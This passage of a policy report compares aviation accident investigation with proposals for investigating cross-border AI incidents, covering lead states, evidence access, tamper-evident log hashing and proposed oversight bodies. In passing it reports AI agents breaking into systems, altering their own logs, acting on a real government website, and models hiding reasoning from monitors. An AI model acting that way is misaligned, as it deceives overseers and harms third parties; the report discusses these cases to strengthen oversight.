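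The table shows what would happen under four rules if the lead state had only its own legal powers and the other states had no right to take part. Country F is a neutral state with no role in the incident.

| Lead state | Evidence it can secure | Witnesses it can compel | Motive to conceal | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the developer state | Training records, test results and the developer's logs | The developer's engineers | Strong, if the developer is a leading national company | B and C, and D and E, where patients died |
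| B, the host state | Servers and records of who had access to them | Data centre staff | Usually weak, but strong if someone in B tampered with the system | A, C, D and E |
| D, the worst-affected state | Hospital records, devices and networks | Doctors and hospital IT staff | Moderate, if its hospitals had no backup plan | A, B, C and E |
| F, a neutral state | Only what the others hand over | Nobody involved | Weak, unless F depends on one of the others | A, B, C, D and E, unless F invites them |

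If A led the investigation, its investigators would get access to the model fastest and probably have the most specialists available. But A would be judging its own company, much as China has been investigating its own state-owned airline since the China Eastern crash. Aviation rules reflect the same concern, placing the state of design after the states of registry and operator in the order of states that can take over a neglected investigation.

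State B could copy the data on the servers within hours. But the developer may have spread the work over several countries, so which state leads the investigation could depend on which data centre had spare capacity that night. State B would also have little reason to spend years on a case that harmed nobody there.

D has the most reason to find the cause, though it might prefer to blame a foreign model rather than its own hospitals' lack of preparation. E could also dispute D's claim to be the worst affected, because more patients might have died in E even though more hospitals failed in D. The death counts could change for weeks.

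F would be the most credible leader of an investigation but would have the least power to carry it out. The Netherlands could lead the MH17 investigation because Ukraine handed over its authority, but F would need cooperation from five governments, which non-binding guidance like ICAO's would not secure.

Leadership by the worst-affected state is the best default because its main weakness, limited access to evidence, is easier to fix than A's interest in the findings. A treaty could require A, B and C to preserve evidence and share it with D, but it could not remove A's interest. D could also delegate examination of the model to A's investigators and send an observer. F should take over if D's own government is a suspect, or if D and E cannot agree on a leader within, say, a week. In the meantime, each state would secure the evidence on its own territory.

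### If the developer has published the weights

Suppose the developer in A had published the model's weights, and the firm in C had downloaded and modified them before running its agent in B. The developer might hold no logs of the incident. If A led the investigation, it could secure the training records and question the developer's engineers, but the engineers might never have seen the modified version. A would still have a motive to conceal a flaw in the original, and D and E would still be excluded.

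B would become a stronger candidate, because its servers might hold the only full record of what the agent did. But it could still compel only data centre staff, since the people who modified the model work in C. If the firm in C ran the model on its own computers, there would be no separate host state, and C would control most of the evidence. C would also have a strong motive to blame the original model.

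Publishing the weights would help both D and F, because either could download the original model and test it without asking A. They would still need the firm's modifications, settings and logs to reproduce the failure. D could still compel the hospital witnesses to testify, and F still could not. Publication therefore weakens the case for having the developer state lead the investigation and makes a neutral investigation more practical, as long as C cooperates.

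### If the agent moves between countries

An AI agent can cause harm in one country while running in another. In September 2026, the European Commission was investigating an incident in May in which thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly taken control of a German website. The Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). If the affected state led such investigations, Germany would lead this one, unless it delegated the case to the EU.

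An agent that copies itself to new servers is a harder case. Suppose the hospital agent leaves B and continues from rented machines in two more countries. If the host state led the investigation, the lead would change each time the agent moved, and each host would hold only part of the record. A host could compel its data centre's staff to cooperate, but they might not know what the agent was, and a host whose security had failed might not want to investigate. A could help to identify the model but might have no record of what the agent did after it left B. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns that agents' memory systems may not keep good enough records for investigators to trace what happened.

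D could still lead the investigation, because the hospitals and their staff do not move, although the agent might later harm another country more than it harmed D. Once the affected states have agreed on a lead state, it should keep that role, to avoid repeated handovers. If the agent spread to many countries, F might be the only leader they could all accept, but it would need evidence from every host. Each host should therefore have to preserve its records and send them to the lead state without being asked.

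If nobody can establish where the harm began, the deployer state would be a reasonable fallback, since it can question the people who launched the agent. But it might want to protect them, so the affected states would need full rights to take part in the investigation.

### Legal routes to evidence and witnesses abroad

A government has most power over companies with offices, assets or customers on its territory. If the developer sold its model in D, D could threaten to fine or ban the developer. If only the firm in C did business in D, D would have to press that firm for information the firm might not have.

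D might not even receive an official report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that eight of the twenty, including Canada, Switzerland and South Africa, do not require anyone to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. None of the twenty has a body that combines reports from different companies, so officials could miss a fault that appeared in several places. Even the EU, which requires companies to investigate serious incidents, does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report what they find, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

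States traditionally get evidence from abroad through *mutual legal assistance*, in which one government formally asks another to obtain records or question a witness for a criminal case. This can take months, and the logs may have been deleted by then. In 2025, for example, Anthropic kept users' inputs and its models' outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues.

*The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement* (Deedman and Propp, 2025) describes another obstacle, in American law. The Stored Communications Act bars service providers in the United States from giving the content of communications to foreign governments, and a court might apply this ban to conversations with an AI system. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets a country send requests directly to American companies if it has a special agreement with the United States, but by mid-2025 only Britain and Australia had such agreements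 in force.

Britain made 20,104 requests in the first two years, so the system can handle a large volume. But the agreement removes legal barriers without forcing a company to answer. Requests also cannot target a "U.S. person", which under the CLOUD Act includes American corporations. British police could therefore ask for a foreign hacker's conversations with a model, but could not use the agreement to investigate the American company that built it.

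The EU has a faster system for criminal cases. Since 18 August 2026, an authority in one member state has been able to order a company established or represented in another to produce electronic evidence. Where the company stores the data does not determine whether the order applies, according to *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick. This weakens the argument for letting the host state lead, because investigators can sometimes get the data without that state's help.

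The deadlines are short enough for an emergency. Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026), in *The EU’s E-Evidence Legal Framework*, explain that companies normally have 10 days to produce the data, but only eight hours if there is an imminent threat to life, including one caused by disruption of critical infrastructure. An authority can also order a company to preserve data for 60 days and extend the order by 30. If D were in the EU and the developer offered its services there, a judge in D could probably use the eight-hour deadline.

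But a safety investigator could not use these orders, because they are only for criminal cases. To obtain the content of messages, the suspected crime must also be on a specified list or carry a possible sentence of at least three years. D would have to open a criminal case and persuade the police to share what they found, which could make witnesses less willing to talk. The orders cover data about users and their communications, which probably does not include the weights or training records. They also cannot require an engineer in A to answer questions.

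DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), which draws on two workshops with officials and other specialists, concludes that American limits on disclosure and EU data protection law conflict directly. Talks on an agreement like Britain's had frozen for political reasons. If allies cannot resolve this conflict for ordinary criminal cases, governments should not expect to improvise a solution during an AI emergency. A treaty on AI incidents would need its own way for both safety investigators and police to obtain evidence.

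### A minimum set of participation rights

States would not need identical laws to investigate together. *Physical AI* calls for compatible investigation procedures that preserve the chain of responsibility without exposing sensitive information unnecessarily. The list below adapts Annex 13 to that aim and is not a published proposal. Developer, deployer, host and affected states would each have the right to:

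- receive prompt notice of the incident, even if AI involvement is only suspected;
- ask the lead state to leave evidence untouched until they have inspected it, unless waiting would endanger people;
- appoint a representative, who could bring company engineers as supervised advisers;
- attend tests and the reading of logs, or see agreed results if the model is secret;
- suggest questions for witnesses;
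- comment on the draft report within 30 days and have unresolved technical objections published with it.

In return, each state would have to preserve and hand over relevant evidence and question witnesses on its territory at the lead state's request. It would also have to keep the findings confidential until publication, except for urgent safety warnings. None of these rights would let a representative copy the weights.

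E would have much stronger rights than Britain had after the Air India crash, because E suffered the harm on its own territory. A country whose citizen died in one of D's hospitals could send an expert, as it can after an air accident. States that use the same model but have suffered no harm would not take part, though they should receive safety warnings.

Each state would also need someone to exercise these rights. Chatzipanagiotis has proposed adding independent investigation authorities to the EU's AI rules, according to Ansari. Regulators could fill the role in the meantime, unless they had approved the system themselves.

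### The case against giving rivals any rights

If D were A's rival, A would have good reasons to keep D's representative out. Even without seeing the weights, the representative might learn which attacks get past the model's defences. A promise of confidentiality would give A limited protection if representatives could still warn their own governments, as they can in aviation. This is because a government that learns of a weakness in an AI model can often exploit it as well as guard against it.

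If harm on its territory were enough to give a state the right to take part, a rival could also exaggerate a small disruption, or even provoke one, to get a closer look at a foreign model. Developers in A might then report fewer incidents, for fear that each report would bring in foreign inspectors.

These are good reasons to limit a rival's rights, but A would lose evidence if it excluded the rival completely. Gomez and colleagues point out that, for some of the gravest risks, no single actor can see both how the danger arose and the harm that followed. A has the training records and D has the hospital records, and neither can force the other to share. If A shut D out, D would probably publish its own account based on half the evidence.

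A compromise would be to put F in charge whenever the developer state and an affected state are rivals. F would first confirm that the harm was real and serious, so that D could not gain access with an invented claim. F's investigators would then attend the tests in A, while D would receive the evidence about its own hospitals and the findings on the cause. D could also comment on the draft. This would require D to rely on F's account of the model and A to let F's investigators in.

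## Who holds the black boxes, and who would hold an AI system's records?

A right to examine evidence is of little use if the evidence has disappeared, or if other governments suspect its holder of altering it. In aviation, this problem is worst with flight recorders, which are small, easy to hide and often the best record of a crash. The Soviet Union concealed KAL 007's recorders for nine years, and Russia still has the originals from Smolensk.

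### From the crash site to the laboratory

Most airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound. An armoured, insulated case protects each recorder's memory. Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 carried two recorders, one in the nose and one in the tail, and each stored both sound and data.

Annex 13 lets only qualified people handle a recorder. At the site, investigators normally photograph it where it lies, note its serial number, seal it in a container and list everyone who takes charge of it. If it has been under water, they keep it in fresh water to slow corrosion. ICAO's guidelines advise against opening it or switching it on before it reaches the laboratory, because either could damage the recording. Mongolia's investigation bureau, the AAIIB (2026), requires its staff to move a recorder under protection as quickly as possible and forbids administrative, judicial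 or financial delays to the read-out.

At the laboratory, technicians copy the raw memory and then decode it. According to Kazakhstan's preliminary report on Flight 8243, its data recorders stored 512 numbers a second, with a fixed position for each measurement, such as altitude or heading. Technicians can't interpret the data without a key to those positions, which is one reason laboratories need help from the airline and the manufacturer. Investigators then compare the recordings with each other and with outside sources. On Flight 8243, the recorded time had jumped by 4 minutes 32 seconds partway through the flight, and investigators had to correct for it.

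Many states have no suitable laboratory for reading black boxes. Jordan's investigation unit, for example, has to ask other states for help, according to the country's aviation regulator, CARC. ICAO auditors check whether a state has a process for choosing a laboratory and inviting others to the read-out. Neutrality mattered in all three of the cases below, but it isn't one of Annex 13's criteria for choosing a laboratory.

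### Ethiopian 302: Paris instead of Washington

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 became the second 737 MAX to crash, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. Searchers found both flight recorders the next day. Ethiopia led the investigation but could not read the recorders itself.

The NTSB had a suitable laboratory, but the US regulator had certified the 737 MAX and let it keep flying until 13 March, when most other regulators had already grounded it. Germany declined to read the recorders because it lacked the software for this new type. Ethiopia then chose the BEA's laboratory near Paris.

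The recorders reached France on 14 March, and American specialists joined the Ethiopian team there. The BEA copied the cockpit audio, gave the files to the Ethiopians and said its staff had not listened to them. Within eight days of the crash, investigators had also recovered the flight data and found clear similarities to the earlier crash in Indonesia.

France had some stake in the findings, because it is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, and a French company helps to build the 737 MAX's engines. But the Americans could watch the read-out, so nobody had to assume that France was being honest.

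The governments still disagreed about what the evidence meant. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, blamed the flight-control software and attributed the false sensor readings that triggered it to electrical faults. The NTSB agreed that the software had helped cause the crash, but said Ethiopia had paid too little attention to the crew's response. It also thought that an object, most likely a bird, had broken the sensor. Annex 13 required Ethiopia to attach the American comments to its report, but Ethiopia only linked to an outdated version, so the NTSB published the comments itself.

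The BEA then published its own comments, which also criticised the report's treatment of the crew. This made the American objection harder to dismiss as a defence of Boeing. Both sides had the same data from the read-out in Paris, but they still disagreed about how much the pilots' actions mattered.

### PS752: six months in the suspect's hands

Iran kept the recorders from flight PS752 for more than six months after its forces shot the aircraft down in January 2020. It first said it would not give them to Boeing or the Americans. Later that month an Iranian investigator said they would go to Kyiv, then said Iran was still trying to read them in Iran. Iran asked the United States and France for the equipment to read them but did not get it. In March it told ICAO it would send them to Ukraine.

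The pandemic then made travel difficult. ICAO's *Delay in read out* suggested that an official could avoid quarantine by flying in with the recorders, handing them over on the secure side of the airport and leaving without formally entering the country. The pandemic explains part of the delay, but not the first two months of changing plans.

The BEA finally began the read-out in Paris on 20 July. Investigators from Ukraine, the United States, Canada, Britain and Sweden attended, along with ICAO. Annex 13 gave Canada no right to attend, so Iran was more generous at this stage than the rules required.

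The laboratory recovered both recordings. In August, Iran said the cockpit recording continued for 19 seconds after the first missile exploded, with the crew still trying to control the aircraft. This was important evidence for the families, but it could not show why the missile unit had fired. The delay does not seem to have damaged the recordings, but it left the most important evidence from the aircraft with the government under suspicion and gave other countries months to wonder what Iran was doing with it.

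### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243: both sides in the room

Kazakhstan acted much faster, announcing four days after the crash of 25 December 2024 that it would send the recorders to CENIPA, the Brazilian air force's accident investigation centre. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Transfers Flight Recorders to Brazil for Further Investigation* (2024) quotes Aydos Sarym, a Kazakh member of parliament, calling the decision "Solomonic". Azerbaijan already blamed Russia and distrusted the region's investigators.

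Brazil would have been a weaker choice if investigators had suspected a design fault, because the aircraft was built there. But the main dispute was about a Russian missile, and Brazil had no part in that. Three investigators each from Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Russia were to observe the work, according to *Black boxes from plane crash in Kazakhstan to be analyzed in Brazil* (Ferreira, 2025). The Brazilian air force left all conclusions to Kazakhstan.

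The laboratory began work on 2 January. By 6 January it had finished and sent the data to Kazakhstan, according to RFE/RL's *Brazilian Lab Sends Data From Doomed Flight's Recorders To Kazakh Investigators*. Both recorders were readable, although the crash had damaged the one in the nose. Each held just over two hours of sound from four channels, and investigators recovered about 140 hours of flight data. The recorders themselves later went back to Kazakhstan's commission (Orda's *Flight Recorders from AZAL Crash Arrive from Brazil*).

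### What made the read-outs credible

In all three cases, a laboratory outside the main dispute did the technical work. The laboratory had less reason to alter the recordings than the suspect or the accuser did, and it could leave the politically difficult conclusions to the lead state.

Having rivals present mattered at least as much. Russian investigators who watched the Brazilians copy the memory could not easily claim later that somebody had invented the data. Azerbaijani investigators could make sure nobody left anything out. Neither side had to trust the other, as long as both were competent enough to follow the work.

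Each participant should also leave with a copy, because access can end when relations deteriorate. Poland had copies of the Smolensk recordings, so its experts could keep studying the crash. Only China has the cockpit audio from China Eastern 5735. Annex 13 does not clearly entitle accredited representatives to take home a full set of recordings. Brazil sent the data from Flight 8243 to Kazakhstan, so Azerbaijan and Russia depended on Kazakhstan for later access.

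Voice recordings are the hardest to share because they may contain a pilot's last words and every extra copy could leak. A reasonable compromise would be to store a sealed copy in a third country and allow the participants to open it only together.

### The records an AI system leaves

An airliner must carry recorders, and investigators know where to look for them. The evidence from an AI incident may be spread among several companies, each with its own schedule for deleting data. Ezell and colleagues divide what investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an AI agent used. Investigators would also want the model's exact weights and the host's machine telemetry, such as network traffic and login records.

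| Evidence | Who holds it | How long it lasts | How someone could alter it | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The developer, the deployer or both | From nothing at all to years, depending on the contract | Delete or edit entries | Users' private conversations, business secrets and ways around safeguards |
| System documentation and access | Mainly the developer, and the deployer for its own software | Until the company deletes the files or retires that version | Rewrite the history of changes, or offer a different version for testing | Training methods and defences |
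| Tool information | Deployers, tool suppliers and users | Some details vanish when a session ends | Change permissions or software after the event | Accounts, purchases and browsing |
| Weights | The developer and its host, or anyone if the developer has published them | Indefinitely, if someone saves the exact version | Retrain the model slightly, or substitute another | Everything the model can do, since a copy can be run |
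| Machine telemetry | Mainly the host | Often briefly, because the files are so large | Erase records with an administrator's password | Customers, computing capacity and security arrangements |

Ezell and colleagues recommend that activity logs cover every component of a system, including the filters around the model, and record times and version numbers. Otherwise, investigators might see that a harmful instruction reached the model but not why a filter let it through.

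There may be little time to collect these logs. In 2025, Anthropic kept them for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies, but Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage altogether. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation is needed. Developers could also keep logs longer for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money.

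Information about an agent's use of tools is easier to overlook. If an agent buys the wrong medicine, investigators may need to know what was in the online basket before and after it acted, what errors the website returned, and whose account the agent used. Some of this information may exist only on the user's computer.

Machine telemetry can expose gaps in other records, though it reveals little about why a model acted as it did. If a developer's logs show an agent working for one hour but the data centre's records show it sending traffic for five, the developer's logs are missing four hours. Such checks are more important in AI than in aviation because an agent may alter its own records, as some agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

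### How a digital fingerprint exposes tampering

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. The code therefore works as a fingerprint for the file, but nobody can rebuild the file from it.

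Suppose the hospital agent described earlier has just failed, and the developer in Country A does not want to send its logs to Country D immediately. It could proceed as follows:

1. The developer makes a fixed copy of the logs.
2. It calculates the copy's fingerprint.
3. It sends the fingerprint to D and a neutral state, which record the time they received it.
4. Months later, the developer gives investigators the logs.
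5. The investigators calculate the fingerprint again and compare it with the one on record.

If the logs match the fingerprint, they haven't changed since the developer lodged it. If they don't match, someone has changed the logs, but the fingerprint doesn't show who changed them, when or how. It also can't restore logs that the developer has deleted.

The main weakness is that a fingerprint does not show whether the logs were true or complete to begin with. A developer could remove the embarrassing entries first and then lodge a perfectly valid fingerprint of what was left. It is therefore best to lodge fingerprints automatically, before anyone knows there will be an incident. Each hour's fingerprint can also include the previous one:

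Fingerprint for this hour = hash(this hour's logs + last hour's fingerprint)

If someone later removes or edits an hour of logs, every fingerprint from that hour onwards will be wrong. But the fingerprints cannot reveal events that the system never logged.

Removing a patient's name from a log to protect their privacy changes the log's fingerprint, so an honest redaction would look like tampering. If the developer fingerprints each entry separately, investigators can still check the entries that nobody redacted. The developer should also add a secret random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could guess a short entry, such as a patient's name, and test whether the guess matched the fingerprint.

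### Why running the model again may not settle the matter

If the logs are incomplete, investigators could try to recreate the incident. But a model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Even when the company has turned this randomness off, small rounding differences between computers can change a word. For an agent, one different word may lead to a different action, which changes what it sees next. The websites, emails and other agents it dealt with may also have changed since the incident.

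Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need the same model version, the complete inputs and the original settings. Even with all of these, rare behavior may not reappear. The chance of seeing it at least once is:

Chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance of the behavior in a single run and *n* is the number of independent runs. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, investigators who run it 100 times have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. A company that repeats an incident 100 times without a problem has therefore not shown that its model is safe.

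Without waiting for the model to repeat itself, investigators can feed it the recorded conversation and measure how likely it was to produce each recorded word. If many of the words are very unlikely, the company may have supplied the wrong model or altered the log. This test requires access to the model's internal probabilities, and it may not distinguish two very similar versions of the model.

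### Written reasoning is becoming less reliable

Many of the findings about the Hugging Face attack came from what the agents wrote while they worked. Future investigators may have to rely less on such text. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. An agent's log could therefore be complete and still not show the reasoning behind its most important decision.

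The institute had warned of this in May. By December it had found that some of the properties oversight depends on were weakening faster than it had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

Developers see the same trend. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training and some design changes help models reason without writing anything down. Later training by trial and error, or on text from other models, can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect but expects more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

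Investigators should still collect written reasoning, because a model's written plan to evade its controls is important evidence. But they will have to rely more on tool records and telemetry to check it. Examining a model's internal activity may eventually help, but UK AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. As agents explain less of what they do, developers may therefore need to log more of their actions.

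### Inspection on site or transfer to a neutral laboratory

A neutral laboratory would need much stronger security for a model's weights than for a flight recorder, because a thief would need to copy them only once. The laboratory might also lack the computers and specialised software to run a very large model.

A transfer gives investigators control of the machines, so they can choose their own tests, repeat them without warning the developer and let rival experts watch. If the developer hosted the inspection instead, it could see what the investigators were looking for, delay them or show them a different model.

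Air investigators already visit manufacturers when nobody else can read a part. In the Flight 8243 investigation, they had memory units from the aircraft's GPS receivers examined at the manufacturer, CMC Electronics, according to Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport. A supervised inspection of an AI system could begin with the developer lodging a fingerprint of the weights as soon as it learned of the incident. Investigators would later bring their own computer to recalculate the fingerprint, since the developer's machine could be programmed to display the expected answer. They would run tests that the developer had not seen, with observers from the affected states present. A neutral referee would check the results for secrets before everyone received the same copy, and the investigators would wipe their computer before leaving.

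The developer would still control the building and probably the machines that ran the tests. The fingerprint would not prove that these weights were in use during the incident unless the developer had lodged it beforehand. But investigators could compare the model with the recorded conversation and the host's telemetry, which would make a substitution harder to hide.

Dividing the evidence would usually work best. Logs, tool records and telemetry could go to a neutral laboratory after the developer had deposited digital fingerprints of them and removed unnecessary personal details. The weights would stay with the developer for supervised inspection, unless it had already published them.

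This division would work less well if the developer's government were the suspect, because it could control access to the site and pressure the company's staff. Investigators would then depend even more on records outside that country. The affected states should therefore copy the records they hold without waiting for the developer to agree on a laboratory.

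## What international bodies to investigate AI incidents have been proposed?

Preserved logs help only if somebody has the job of examining them and the power to ask for more. No international body has that job for AI. Most of the proposed ones would instead collect reports, certify national regulators, review research or pass on warnings. The proposals closest to an accident investigation authority are national, and mostly American.

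### National boards on the model of the NTSB

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has argued that an investigative board for AI could help developers and policymakers learn from significant incidents. The break-ins of summer 2026 made the idea more urgent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported on 8 September that experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency. Ten days later, GovAI recommended independent investigations of the most serious cases.

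By early November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual attorneys general were already looking into the Hugging Face incident, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. Most of these bodies enforce the law rather than investigate safety. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that talk of "rogue" agents can draw attention away from the managers who made the decisions, and so help the company defend itself. A safety board could also overlook those managers if it studied only the model, so its founding law should require it to examine organisational failures too.

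*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, by Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, sets out the most detailed plan for a US agency. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident. For example, a developer might claim that its model could not help an amateur attack the power grid. If the developer then caught a user getting such help, it would have to tell the agency, even if the grid kept running.

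The agency would choose which incidents to investigate. It could demand documents, test the model extensively and get some access to its internal workings. Unlike the NTSB, it could also order fixes. This would probably speed up repairs, but as both investigator and regulator, the agency might have to investigate a failure of its own orders. The regime would cover only models that a developer had released to the public, so it would probably have missed the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in an internal test.

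In March 2026 Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy, proposed a smaller, state-level scheme for Utah. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt companies from some legal requirements while they try out AI products under its supervision. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes how officials, developers and industry experts would investigate together if an AI system caused direct harm. Companies with these exemptions would also sign a pledge to publish the findings.

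Utah would have some leverage over companies that want the exemptions, but none over a developer that never joined. Developers would also be among the investigators, while under Annex 13, manufacturers can only advise the investigators. Sipics told StateScoop that the United States was still "a ways off" from a federal system of this kind.

For now, the US federal government leaves most of the investigating to developers. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), within days the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. The practices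 cover near-misses and include keeping tamper-resistant logs, finding the root cause and strengthening controls before restarting a system.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would count unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control over a model, as a critical safety incident even if nobody was harmed, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It would also create a public federal register of leading developers. A future board could use the definition to identify cases and the register to identify the companies responsible.

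### An industry exchange and a pilot's objections

Technology companies have proposed their own reporting system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented the draft on 4 August. The drafters included Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, as well as Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. All four belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members.

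Under the draft, a member would have to report any AI system that entered someone else's system without permission or exposed confidential information, as well as certain near-misses, even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the member would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate" and describe its repairs within 90 days. It would also have to preserve the agent's instructions, actions and permissions. SAFE would then look for failures that recurred across companies and recommend ways to prevent them.

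These duties are stricter in some ways than California's law, but they would bind only companies that chose to join. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the best-known incidents of the summer, did not belong to the alliance when it published the draft, Cybersecurity Dive reported. SAFE was still active in September, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026).

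SAFE's sponsors compare it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots and controllers confidentially report safety problems to NASA. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an agent, which can monitor everything the agent does, is its flight recorder. These comparisons mix up two parts of aviation safety. NASA collects people's accounts of close calls and mistakes, while investigation authorities read flight recorders after a crash. SAFE would be much closer to NASA's system, since it could analyse what members sent but could not collect other evidence itself.

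Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official with a commercial pilot's licence, once reported to NASA's system that he had clipped the edge of restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction. In *Safe for Whom?*, published in CircleID in August 2026, he writes that he felt able to report this because NASA neither regulates nor employs pilots, and because prompt reporting gave him limited immunity.

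Accascina points out that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Participating organisations would run SAFE, and governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers". He also asks who would decide what to publish, since a company might claim that merely embarrassing information is a security risk. He proposes keeping reports confidential but publishing their lessons by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that someone other than the company can review.

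A reader's comment on CircleID raised a harder problem to fix: pilots report partly because they get immunity, which lawmakers would struggle to offer AI companies after so many failures. Outsiders may also never notice an AI incident, whereas controllers can see an aircraft stray on radar. Accascina agreed, but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record. This would be modestly useful while companies mostly investigate alone.

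### Certifying states on ICAO's pattern

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify states instead of companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the government's rules and enforcement met an international standard, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities. ICAO relies mainly on publicity to enforce its standards, but under this plan members could ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified states and stop exporting specialised chips to them.

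The plan was not designed to investigate individual incidents. The organisation could require a working investigation authority for certification, which would give governments a stronger reason to create one than ICAO's audit scores have. But a certificate would have the same limits as a good audit score.

Later proposals also call for a global organisation but differ over who would lead it. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). An article on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog recommends modelling it on ICAO's system, in which states disclose where their rules differ from the organisation's standards, and argues that states are more likely to comply when they can see what others do. This is too optimistic about accident investigation, where states score worst in ICAO's audits.

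In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in February that the world urgently needed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites under agreements with the states concerned, so an AI body modelled on it could have its own investigators. But nobody appears to have published a detailed plan in 2026 for a standing international team to investigate AI incidents.

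### Scientific panels and shared databases

A scientific panel can tell governments what researchers know about AI risks, but it does not question witnesses or collect logs. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, modelled their panel on the UN's climate panel. Experts from around the world would regularly assess AI's capabilities and risks. The panel would have no regulatory power, would protect companies' intellectual property and would need stable funding that kept its analysis independent. The proposal, whose co-authors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists the source of that funding as a question for further discussion.

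The UN has since created a scientific panel of its own, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states could take part in the dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A panel could help investigators by judging how reliable their methods are, including how much weight to give a reconstruction if the model may have recognised that it was being tested. But someone else would have to establish the facts of a case.

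In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met in London to discuss how to prepare for serious AI incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* lists the ideas that won support there, including national and shared international incident databases. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, objected to a similar American plan in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). He said sweeping duties could burden companies, expose them to lawsuits and produce little useful information. Limiting compulsory reports to the gravest events, as the plan's supporters suggest, would address much of the concern about burden but not the one about lawsuits.

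### An alert network and the Manchester Compact

Some proposals aim to provide fast warnings. In December 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, including children. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the offices of the social network X. xAI blocked the images only in countries where they were illegal. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* blames the lack of any channel for a joint response.

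The essay proposes a rapid response network of existing national AI safety institutes, including those of Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and India. China would also take part. Members would have to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours of an AI harm crossing borders. Separate notification agreements would oblige governments to respond as far as their own laws allowed. These agreements would need no new treaty body and could start within months. The institutes could presumably use their own staff and budgets. The network would help contain an incident, but the proposal includes no power to establish the cause.

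The trigger would also need improvement, because a government can't pass on an incident it doesn't know about. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that thresholds work in practice only if it is clear who holds which data at each stage.

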